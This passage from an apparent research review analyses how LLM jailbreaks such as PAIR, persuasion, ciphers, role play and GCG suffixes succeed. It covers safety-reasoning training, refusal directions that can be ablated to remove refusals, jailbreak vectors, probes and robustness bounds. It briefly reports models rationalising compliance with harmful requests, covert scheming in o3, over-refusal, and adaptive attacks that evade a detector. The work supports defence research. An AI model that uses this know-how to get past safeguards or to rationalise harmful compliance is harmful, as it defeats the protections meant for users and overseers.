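In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which had no safety training. They trained one version of each on 5,000 plain harmful requests paired with short refusals, and another on the same requests paired with reasoning that ended in a refusal. The training data for both versions also included 30,000 harmless requests but no jailbreaks, so every attack in the table below belongs to a held-out family.

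Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reasoning by following guidelines to work in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the scores. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts, as OpenAI did with its policy.

| Attack success rate (%) | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
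| None (direct request) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Self Cipher tells the model that it is an expert in a secret code, then gives examples in ordinary language. Despite its name, it doesn't encode anything, so the zeros in that row are not evidence about real ciphers.

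Reasoning training helped against every attack, but by very different amounts. Human-written jailbreaks and Self Cipher, which mostly put misleading text around a request, almost stopped working. The three attacks that rewrite the request still succeeded 34% to 71% as often as before. The reasoning seems to have made the models much better at ignoring misleading text but only somewhat better at recognizing a harmful request when it is reworded.

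Training on more refusals did not make up for a lack of reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained models on a smaller set with 800 harmful requests. Without reasoning, moving the 8B model from the smaller set to the larger one cut the success rate of direct requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but the rate for human-written jailbreaks rose from 31.5% to 45.5% and the rate for persuasion rose from 84% to 92%. The share of harmful requests in the training mix also fell, from 24% to 14%, which may explain some of the rise. With reasoning, the larger set made all the attacks in this comparison less successful on both models.

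On the smaller set, a model trained only to reason in steps gave harmful answers to 30% of human-written jailbreaks, about the same as the 31.5% for refusal training. Teaching it to evaluate its own reasoning cut this to 11%, and teaching it to base its answer on the resulting safety score cut it further to 4.5%. In one example, a model that hadn't been taught to use the score gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then answered anyway.

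Wang and colleagues also tried patching the models by changing only the prompt. PAIR mostly succeeded by inventing roles and scenarios, so they added a guideline about these. PAIR's success fell from 68% to 14% on the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% on the 70B one. The same guideline didn't help the refusal-trained 8B model and lowered PAIR's success on the 70B version by only 10 points. Somebody had to see the attack first, so this isn't transfer, but a patch that needs no retraining would let a developer respond much faster.

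### Whether the refusal-trained models already knew enough

Wang and colleagues think refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks because it doesn't reliably use the information about harm already in the model. Their main evidence comes from sampling several answers to each prompt. They count an attack as a failure if a separate model, Llama Guard 3, classifies at least one of the answers as safe. The table shows the success rates on the refusal-trained 8B model.

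| Attack success rate (%) | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

These drops are less impressive than they look, because the scoring rule would produce large drops even for a model that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, an attack succeeds under this rule with probability p^N, where N is the number of answers. For example, if a model refuses 5% of all requests at random, attacks succeed 95% of the time with one answer per request, but only 0.95^64, or about 4%, of the time with 64 answers.

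Harmless questions about the past would provide a control. If the model refuses them as often as harmful ones, its occasional refusals don't show that it recognizes harm.

Llama Guard's mistakes have the same effect. If it wrongly classifies 5% of harmful answers as safe, it will make at least one such mistake in 96% of sets of 64 harmful answers, and the attack will then count as a failure although every answer was harmful. Llama Guard, not the model under test, also determines which answer is safe. A developer could use this procedure in a product, but the protection would come from an outside filter, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

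The persuasion results also limit the argument. With 64 answers per prompt, the attack succeeds only if all of them are harmful. If every persuasive prompt had a 92% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, that would happen only 0.5% of the time. It actually happened 32% of the time, so for about a third of these prompts, Llama Guard classified none of the model's answers as safe, and any relevant knowledge the model had was of little use.

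Variation between answers also helps attackers, who can repeat a request until one answer is harmful.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the failures is that a short refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial shortcuts, such as the usual wording of harmful requests. They connect this to a bound from the theory of learning:

error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + distance between the two + λ

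Here the error is the attack success rate, the distance compares the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt, and λ is an error that remains even with ideal training. In their plots, the refusal-trained model's activations separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks landed among the harmless ones. This is a version of the fading hypothesis in which distance is measured between the model's activations. However, the bound only limits how bad the failures could get, so a large distance doesn't prove that an attack will work.

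### Choosing an answer without an outside judge

The argument would be stronger if the model's internals could be used to identify the safe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* on six small open models that they had trained on safety reasoning written by other models. When they sampled eight answers per request, more than half the answers were safe for many of the requests that had first received a harmful one.

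They then chose one of the eight answers by comparing the trained model with the original model it came from:

similarity = cos(activations of the trained model, activations of the original model)

Both models read the same prompt and answer, and the comparison uses the activations at the last token. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, so Pathmanathan and Huang picked the answer with the lowest similarity. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three sets of harmful prompts. Picking an answer at random made almost no difference. Picking the answer in which the model was most confident made attacks 46% to 87% more successful.

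This is better evidence for Wang and colleagues' view, because the activations contain information about safety that the model doesn't fully use when it answers. It also suggests that the original model's unsafe behaviour remains after the training. The problem persisted after reinforcement learning, since the same selection method still reduced attack success by 22% to 48%.

An answer that differs from the original model's may be an unnecessary refusal. The method lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and by 11.4% on MMLU, so it doesn't select only for safety.

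### Models that reason their way into compliance

Learning to reason does not by itself make a model safer. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that training on harmless mathematics and code made open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters less safe. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests before this training and to 60% to 95% afterwards, without any jailbreak from the user.

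The models often generated their own excuses for answering harmful requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one generated the explanation that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others treated a request as hypothetical or as part of a story. Persuasion attacks use the same excuses. The researchers found none of the phrases typical of these excuses in the public training data of one affected model, s1.1, which was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

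Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning of this kind, so it can't account for all of them. The researchers also found a general increase in compliance. Their threshold for a harmful answer was low, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the highest rates probably include many mildly harmful answers.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them whether each request was safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into complying, it had also recognized the harm in its chain of thought. This evidence doesn't depend on sampling many answers, and it supports the claim that models have knowledge they fail to use. But the requests were undisguised, so we can't tell from this result whether the models would also recognize harm behind a persuasive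 story or a change of tense.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of one 7B model restored its refusal rate to more than 95%, with no loss of reasoning ability. Fifty examples are far too few to teach a model what is harmful, so they probably restored the link between its refusals and its existing knowledge of harm. Safety reasoning was less effective against jailbreaks, as the WildJailbreak results showed.

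### Written rules, worked cases and plain refusals

Deliberative alignment has models reason from detailed rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that worked cases would generalize better, much as precedents help judges apply a statute to a situation its drafters didn't foresee. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, they compared a long list of rules with a short principle plus cases.

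They first put each kind of guidance in the prompt without training the model. On Llama 3 8B, instructions to reason from the rules raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to 78% and persuasion's from 19% to 62%. Instructions to reason from cases were only slightly better than rules. On Deepthought 8B, a reasoning model, both kinds of guidance helped, and cases helped more. A model that hasn't learned to reason well may be easier to manipulate when it is told to think about whether to comply.

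They then fine-tuned both models on 500 harmful requests, paired with plain refusals or with one of the two kinds of reasoning.

| Attack success rate (%) | Llama 3 8B: PAIR / persuasion | Deepthought 8B: PAIR / persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44 / 19 | 84 / 49 |
| Plain refusals | 37 / 9 | 51 / 6 |
| Reasoning from rules | 38 / 15 | 80 / 40 |
| Reasoning from cases | 30 / 12 | 79 / 31 |

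Cases worked better than rules in all four comparisons, but plain refusals worked better than cases in three of them. On Deepthought, plain refusals cut the success of persuasion by 88%, compared with 36% for cases. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result that reasoning protects much better than refusals do.

Over-refusal explains part of the disagreement. The models trained on plain refusals became much less willing to answer the harmless requests in XSTest, while the drop was smaller for those trained on reasoning. Some of the apparent protection against persuasion therefore came from refusing indiscriminately.

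The starting model matters too. Wang and colleagues' large gains were on base models. When they trained the same Llama 3 8B chat model that Jin and colleagues used, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell only from 32% to 26%. This relative reduction of 19% is close to the 23% that Jin and colleagues got with rule-based reasoning on that model. Reasoning helped more against past-tense attacks, whose success rate fell from 21% to 6%.

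Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training did even better in Wang and colleagues' test, where both attacks succeeded against them 2% to 4% of the time. The comparison may make these two defences look better than they are, because an early version of the paper measured helpfulness with coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks, which can miss over-refusal. In *MixAT*'s tests, models trained with latent adversarial training refused many harmless requests.

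Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the model's own case-based reasoning, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and for the quality of its reasoning. They report that this improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal. If so, the weakness in the table may come more from training on a fixed set of 500 examples, some with faulty reasoning, than from the use of cases.

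### When the written reasoning becomes a weakness

Training a model to reason in English may not prepare it to reason about safety in other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* reports a small experiment where training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on translated safety reasoning worked better than training it only in English. BlueDot's interpretation is that the model writes its chain of thought in the language of the prompt, so a Hausa request would call for safety reasoning in Hausa, which English-only training doesn't cover. An experiment on one small model isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

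Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's safe refusals can also make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, this training raised the success rate of multilingual jailbreaks on every model tested, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced the increase and sometimes reversed it.

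Attackers may also be able to exploit any reasoning they can see. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that visible reasoning can leak harmful information and reveal how a model decides what to refuse. They aim to train the deliberation into the weights, so that the model benefits from it without writing it out.

OpenAI later used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions, such as hiding rule-breaking from the user. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests of OpenAI's o3 model. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI says its results depend on being able to read and trust the chain of thought. Without that, developers would lose a way of checking what the model is doing.

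Training a model to respond safely without first writing out its reasoning could protect it against fewer kinds of jailbreak. Without a chain of thought, the model may have to decode a request written in cipher while writing its answer. Persuasive requests need no decoding, so the model might learn to refuse those without written reasoning. Testing the same model on both kinds of attack, with and without a chain of thought, would show how much of its protection depends on the written steps.

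## Measurements of what different jailbreaks change inside the model

Most of the experiments so far judge a model by its answers. But an optimized suffix and a persuasive story can get similar harmful answers whether or not they change the same thing inside the model. Methods that train against disturbed activations are based on the hope that different jailbreaks have much the same effect inside the model. Researchers can check this by measuring activations in open-weight models.

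### How to find a direction

The activations at one layer and one token are a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and we can treat the list as a point in space. To find what separates two kinds of prompt, researchers average the points for each kind and subtract:

r = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 4). Two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The difference between the averages, r, is (3, 4), and its length is 5. Dividing r by its length gives the direction alone, u = (0.6, 0.8).

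To measure how strongly a prompt activates this direction, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in u and add the results. The harmful request at (4, 5) scores 6.4 and the harmless one at (1, 1) scores 1.4. Researchers can then change the activations in two ways while the model runs:

adding: new x = x + r

removing: new x = x − (score of x) × u

Adding r moves the harmless request from (1, 1) to (4, 5), where the harmful request started. Removing r's direction from the harmful request moves it to (0.16, −0.12), where its score is zero.

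If adding r makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. If removing r makes the model answer harmful requests, refusal depends on it. A difference between the averages would not establish either claim by itself, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in ways that may have nothing to do with refusal, such as their vocabulary.

### The refusal direction

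Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position after the request, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate requests. When they removed this direction at every layer, the models answered harmful requests they normally refused. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the models had not simply broken down.

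They also measured how a suffix attack affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests activated the direction strongly, with or without a random suffix of the same length. An optimized suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This plausibly explains how gibberish can stop a refusal without altering the request, but the evidence comes from one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models.

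Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the requests into 13 other languages and repeated the removal test. Removing a direction computed from English alone made models answer harmful requests in all the other languages. When the direction was computed from German, Chinese or Thai instead, removing it made models answer about 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language.

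This is good evidence for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that refusals carry over between languages because the model represents a request in much the same way in each. But the same study measured how often the models answered harmful requests before anyone removed anything:

| Harmful requests answered (%) | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
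| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The refusal direction was present in Yoruba as well. Gemma already complied with 57% of the Yoruba requests, and removing the English refusal direction raised that to 87%. The researchers found that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, but that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Harmful requests in those languages therefore activate the direction too weakly to trigger a refusal. So a model can have one refusal mechanism for every language and still protect its users much less reliably in some languages than in others.

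### Vectors taken from one jailbreak and used on another

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied the same subtraction to jailbreaks. For each type of jailbreak, they recorded the activations at the end of each of 352 harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector". They then collected 20 successful prompts of each type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector, and subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed the prompts.

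All the prompts had worked before subtraction, so the success rate starts at 100%. The table gives the success rate after subtracting selected vectors, averaged across jailbreak types. The Italian row is the average of the reported results for the individual types.

| Vector taken from | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about writing style | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
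| GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Role play as an evil confidant | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Harmless tasks around the request | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Translation into Italian | 36.2% | 15.4% | 4.2% | – |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Nearly every vector stopped nearly every type of jailbreak. For example, the vector from GCG's gibberish stopped role-play jailbreaks, and the vectors from readable jailbreaks stopped GCG. When Ball and colleagues instead added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, Vicuna 13B gave harmful answers to between 34% and 83% of them, compared with 3% when they added a random vector.

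Subtracting some vectors was less effective. With the Wikipedia vector subtracted, 35% of the style-rule prompts still worked on Vicuna 13B, as did 35% of one kind of role play. The Wikipedia vectors were also slightly less similar to the others, whose cosines with one another were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the effect may fade as the vectors become less alike. Subtracting the Italian vector was the least effective, but translating a request into Italian jailbroke Vicuna 13B only 3.7% of the time, so that vector mostly captures how the model represents Italian and has little to do with jailbreaking.

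A measure against one type of jailbreak protected against almost all the others, but the way the researchers built the vectors makes some of this unsurprising. Each vector points from a harmful request that the model refuses toward a version that it answers. If refusal depends on one direction, as Arditi and colleagues found, then every jailbreak that works must make that direction less active, and every vector will include a loss of refusal. Subtracting any of them therefore restores some refusal. The jailbreaks may still produce this shared result through different mechanisms, so the results are weaker evidence for a general disposition than they seem.

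The test prompts were also all harmful, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well. Ball and colleagues left out Base64, ROT13 and multi-turn attacks, and they suggest that many-shot prompts may work differently. These are among the attacks least obviously explained by a shared mechanism.

The study also tested whether different jailbreaks all work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Most of the effective jailbreaks did reduce the activation of a harmfulness direction by the end of the prompt, but the size of the reduction did not match how well a jailbreak worked. Hiding a request among requests for poems lowered the activation about as much as any method, but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. Asking the model to play an evil confidant lowered it much less on Qwen and succeeded 97% of the time.

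### Different attacks, different signals

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their refusal direction might represent harm or danger. Later studies, which *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, distinguished harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a separate refusal direction in the formatting tokens that follow it. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, so describing refusal as a single direction is too simple.

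Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions for successful jailbreaks from three families. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, just before the model began its answer, they found:

| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | active | active |
| Role play | active | suppressed |
| Rewriting by PAIR | suppressed | active |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |
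| Harmless request | inactive | inactive |

This is fairly direct evidence that the attacks work differently inside the model. A patch that teaches the model to refuse when it detects harm could help against role play but would do little against PAIR, because the model doesn't detect harm in PAIR's prompts. The PAIR row is also hard to explain with the simplest account of refusal, since the refusal direction was active and the model still complied. At a middle layer, however, the directions merge into one, so measuring them can't distinguish the three attacks.

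Both directions became active again while the model was writing. In harmful answers to role play and PAIR, they were about as active as in other harmful answers, and the code attack showed the same pattern more weakly. So activations may be more alike across attacks during an answer than before it, which is the assumption behind circuit breakers.

*NeuroBreak* (2025) presents a tool for inspecting the neurons involved in jailbreaks. An expert who used it similarly concluded that some attack families exploit a shared failure, while rewritten instructions work through a separate mechanism. One expert's reading of a few attacks is weak evidence, but it agrees with the training experiments, in which protection against suffixes often failed against rewritten instructions.

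### Probes that miss new attacks

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about the prompt or the answer. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new prompts from attack methods included in the training data, where guessing would score 50%, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

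Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes carried over well only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, and that defences may need to adapt to each.

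For some models, each held-out attack produced few successful jailbreaks to test a probe on. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300. Kirch and colleagues also say that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

A probe might also miss a shared feature because it is trained only to separate the examples in its training set. If the successful prompts in that set happen to share a style, the probe can rely on the style instead of a weaker signal common to all jailbreaks. It will then fail on a new attack without that style, even though the common signal is there. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for detecting harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. The paper attributes this drop to the probes learning superficial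 patterns.

Kirch and colleagues' probing results are therefore compatible with Ball and colleagues' steering results. Jailbreaks have something in common, as the steering results show, but a probe trained on only some attacks won't necessarily learn it. Refusal training also relies on learning from examples, so the probing results may better predict the effect of training a model against a particular jailbreak. The comparison is loose, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

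When Kirch and colleagues used their probes to push the activations away from compliance, the models did answer fewer plain harmful requests, and the best probe worked better than a short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. So a feature can evidently affect refusal without being the one that the next attack exploits.

### A direction for jailbreaks that use images

Some models accept images as well as text, which gives attackers another way to jailbreak them. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding even a blank image to harmful requests raised the attack success rate on one such model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, by 28%.

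They computed a direction from the average activations of requests that a model refused to those of requests that it answered, all from a dataset called HADES. They then measured how far adding an image moved each request along this direction:

shift = (activations with the image − activations without it) · jailbreak direction

The dot stands for the multiply-and-add score from the worked example. Images that led to a harmful answer produced larger shifts than images that didn't. This held for a second dataset, for prompts in which only the image revealed the harmful subject, and for several attacks that disguise or optimize the image. Harmless image-text pairs produced shifts close to zero. As the researchers added more noise to harmful images, both the shift and the success rate fell.

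They also subtracted the shift while the model ran. This made three models safer on seven datasets and preserved their performance on three tests of ordinary tasks. The preserved performance partly addresses the objection to Ball and colleagues' experiment, because the correction had little effect on harmless inputs.

But the direction again runs from refused requests to answered ones, so it was likely to fit any successful attack to some extent. The attacks also have more in common than suffixes and ciphers do, since they all work by adding an image. A direction that carries over from one image dataset to another is good evidence that image attacks share a mechanism, but weaker evidence about text attacks.

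The harmful answers often contained safety warnings, which suggests that the models had detected the harm and answered anyway. This resembles the role-play row in Chua and colleagues' measurements. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports the same behavior in reasoning models, which called requests harmful in their chain of thought and then complied.

### Why one prompt works on many models

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a 2026 study of 20 open-weight models and 33 jailbreak methods, examines how jailbreak prompts transfer from one model to another, not whether training a model against one jailbreak protects it against others.

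Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe the method in an earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied the 33 methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. A prompt's strength on a model is the average harmfulness of its ten answers. To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations:

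similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

If each model has 1,000 such pairs and 500 of them appear in both, the similarity is 500 / 1,500, or one third.

Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, a prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Because similar models might also have had similar safety training, the researchers made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. Jailbreaks then transferred between the two more often. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit something basic about how models represent text, not only gaps in any one company's safety training.

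None of this measures r(A→B), because the researchers did not train a model against one attack and test it on another. Every jailbreak transfers perfectly between two identical models. If a developer then trains one of them to refuse role-play jailbreaks, ciphers may work on it as well as before or may stop working, and the perfect transfer between the original models is consistent with either result.

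The 2026 version adds the finding that role-play jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. The researchers suggest that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on features particular to each model. If natural-language attacks do exploit the same weakness, a patch for one might be more likely to help against another. A simpler explanation for the ciphers is that models with half a billion parameters and models with 70 billion differ greatly in what they can decode.

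### From a shared direction to a general disposition

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse whatever kind of jailbreak is used, and removing the direction helps every kind succeed. These tests establish that models have a common mechanism for refusing. They don't show whether training a model to recognize one kind of jailbreak will help it recognize another, because the training has to change what triggers the mechanism, while the tests switch it on or off directly.

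Fine-tuning a model to refuse one jailbreak could work in at least two ways. It could make the refusal direction respond to weaker signs of harm, which would help against many attacks but might also cause more refusals of harmless requests. Or it could connect refusal to some feature of that one jailbreak, such as gibberish at the end of the prompt. In both cases the model would still have a refusal direction, and subtracting a jailbreak vector would probably still work. Steering results are therefore poor evidence of whether a model has learned a general disposition to refuse or separate defenses against particular jailbreaks.

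Park and colleagues' GCG patch looks like the second case, since it stopped GCG but made the model more likely to answer other toxic prompts. The Yoruba results are also concerning because, even after years of safety training, leading open models made little use of the shared direction in that language.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give another reason for caution. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks the model can't do and of questions too vague to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. But adding any of them had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused nearly everything. The directions differed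 mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

So two directions can have the same effect on refusal even if they represent different things, and a vector that works across jailbreak types does not necessarily reflect a cause those types share. Joad and colleagues' results also make it a more serious problem that Ball and colleagues' test included no harmless prompts.

Removing the safety direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to certain subjects or styles. Training would be a step towards a general disposition if it strengthened the core, but closer to a patch if it strengthened only the specific features.

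Researchers could find out which of these a patch does by training a model against one attack family and measuring how strongly prompts from other families activate the refusal direction before and after training. They would also need to test harmless prompts in the same formats to rule out a general shift towards refusing. Ball and colleagues steered models that were already trained, so their results don't include this comparison.

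Chua and colleagues come closest, with a training method aimed at the directions themselves. On harmful requests, part of their loss is:

loss = max(0, m − harmfulness score) + max(0, m − refusal score)

The scores are cosines with the two directions, and m is the level both scores should reach. On harmless requests, the loss instead penalizes any positive score. The method applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch attacks that hide the harm until the model starts writing. Other loss terms teach ordinary refusals and keep the model's harmless answers close to the original ones.

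The average success of four jailbreak attacks fell by about 79% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and both models over-refused slightly less than the originals. On Llama, role-play and PAIR prompts now activated both directions, much as plain harmful requests do. The researchers had computed the original directions from requests without jailbreaks. Some of the gain may come from the ordinary refusal training in the loss, so the link between the directions may account for less than the full 79%.

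This is the best evidence in these measurements that training can turn a shared mechanism into broader protection. It also suggests that ordinary safety training hadn't done so, since the two directions diverged in models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained to refuse. Attackers can also target such directions. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used adaptive attacks that got past a detector built on them 46% of the time on average, although the detector had stopped every attack in some earlier tests.

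## What theory predicts about robustness to unseen attacks

Experiments can only test attacks that already exist. A theorem could cover future attacks too, but researchers can usually prove one only for a model much simpler than a chatbot. How well the theorem applies to jailbreaks depends on what they had to simplify.

### Short suffixes and long ones

A long suffix gives an attacker more room to search, but training against long suffixes is slow. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on short ones is enough. They studied a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains N examples, each a list of d numbers with the answer given by a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the answer for a new list. The attacker adds M more examples at the end, which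 stand for the tokens of a suffix, and shifts the numbers in each by a limited amount.

If training uses M_train altered examples and the attack uses M_test, the model's error satisfies:

error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

O(...) means "at most some constant times this". Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. For an attack with M_test = 100, training on 10 altered examples gives 100²/10⁴ = 1. If M_test rises to 400, training on 20 gives 1 again.

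This result doesn't mean that training on ten-token suffixes will stop hundred-token attacks, because nobody knows the constants for a real model, and "of order 10" could mean 3 or 300. The proof also assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the prompt, and that training minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.

The bound is also weak. Training on 10 altered examples stops the bound from growing with the length of the attack, but training on all 100 would make its last term 10,000 times smaller. In its exact form, the bound is always more than four times the error of a model that predicts zero for every prompt. No attack can change that model's answer, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the trained model does any better.

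Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens generated by five methods. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks of every length by at least 30%. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate rose with √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. For BEAST and GCQ, two other searches for token strings, the relationship held on only some models, and on Llama 3 it was not statistically significant for either. The remaining two attacks almost never worked after training, so their success rates varied too little for a meaningful correlation.

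These correlations are weak evidence for a square-root rule, because attack success would also rise with √M_test/M_train if the training length had to grow in direct proportion to the attack length. Comparing how well the two rules fit would be a better test.

All of this is transfer within the suffix family, but Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks from outside it, PAIR and DeepInception, on two of the models. DeepInception hides a request in nested fictional scenes.

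| Attack success rate (%) | No training | 5-token suffixes | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suffix training helped a good deal against both, but longer suffixes brought no steady improvement against PAIR. If learning to resist suffixes protected the models from PAIR, we would expect better suffix training to help more. The protection may instead come from training the models to refuse harmful requests, which every version did. A control trained on plain requests would settle this, as it would have for R2D2. The team also did not measure over-refusal.

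*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* extends the proof to training on disturbed embeddings, with a bound that shrinks as the disturbances get larger. In tests on six chat models, this training cut PAIR's success by 45% to 88%. Some models gave much worse answers after the training. For Mistral 7B, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 91% to 16%.

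### Whether a long enough prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic result. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one safe:

P(text) = w × P_harmful(text) + (1 − w) × P_safe(text)

Safety training lowers w, the weight of the harmful source before any prompt. The prompt then multiplies the odds of the harmful source by P_harmful(prompt)/P_safe(prompt), much as each dialogue does in Arora and colleagues' account of many-shot attacks.

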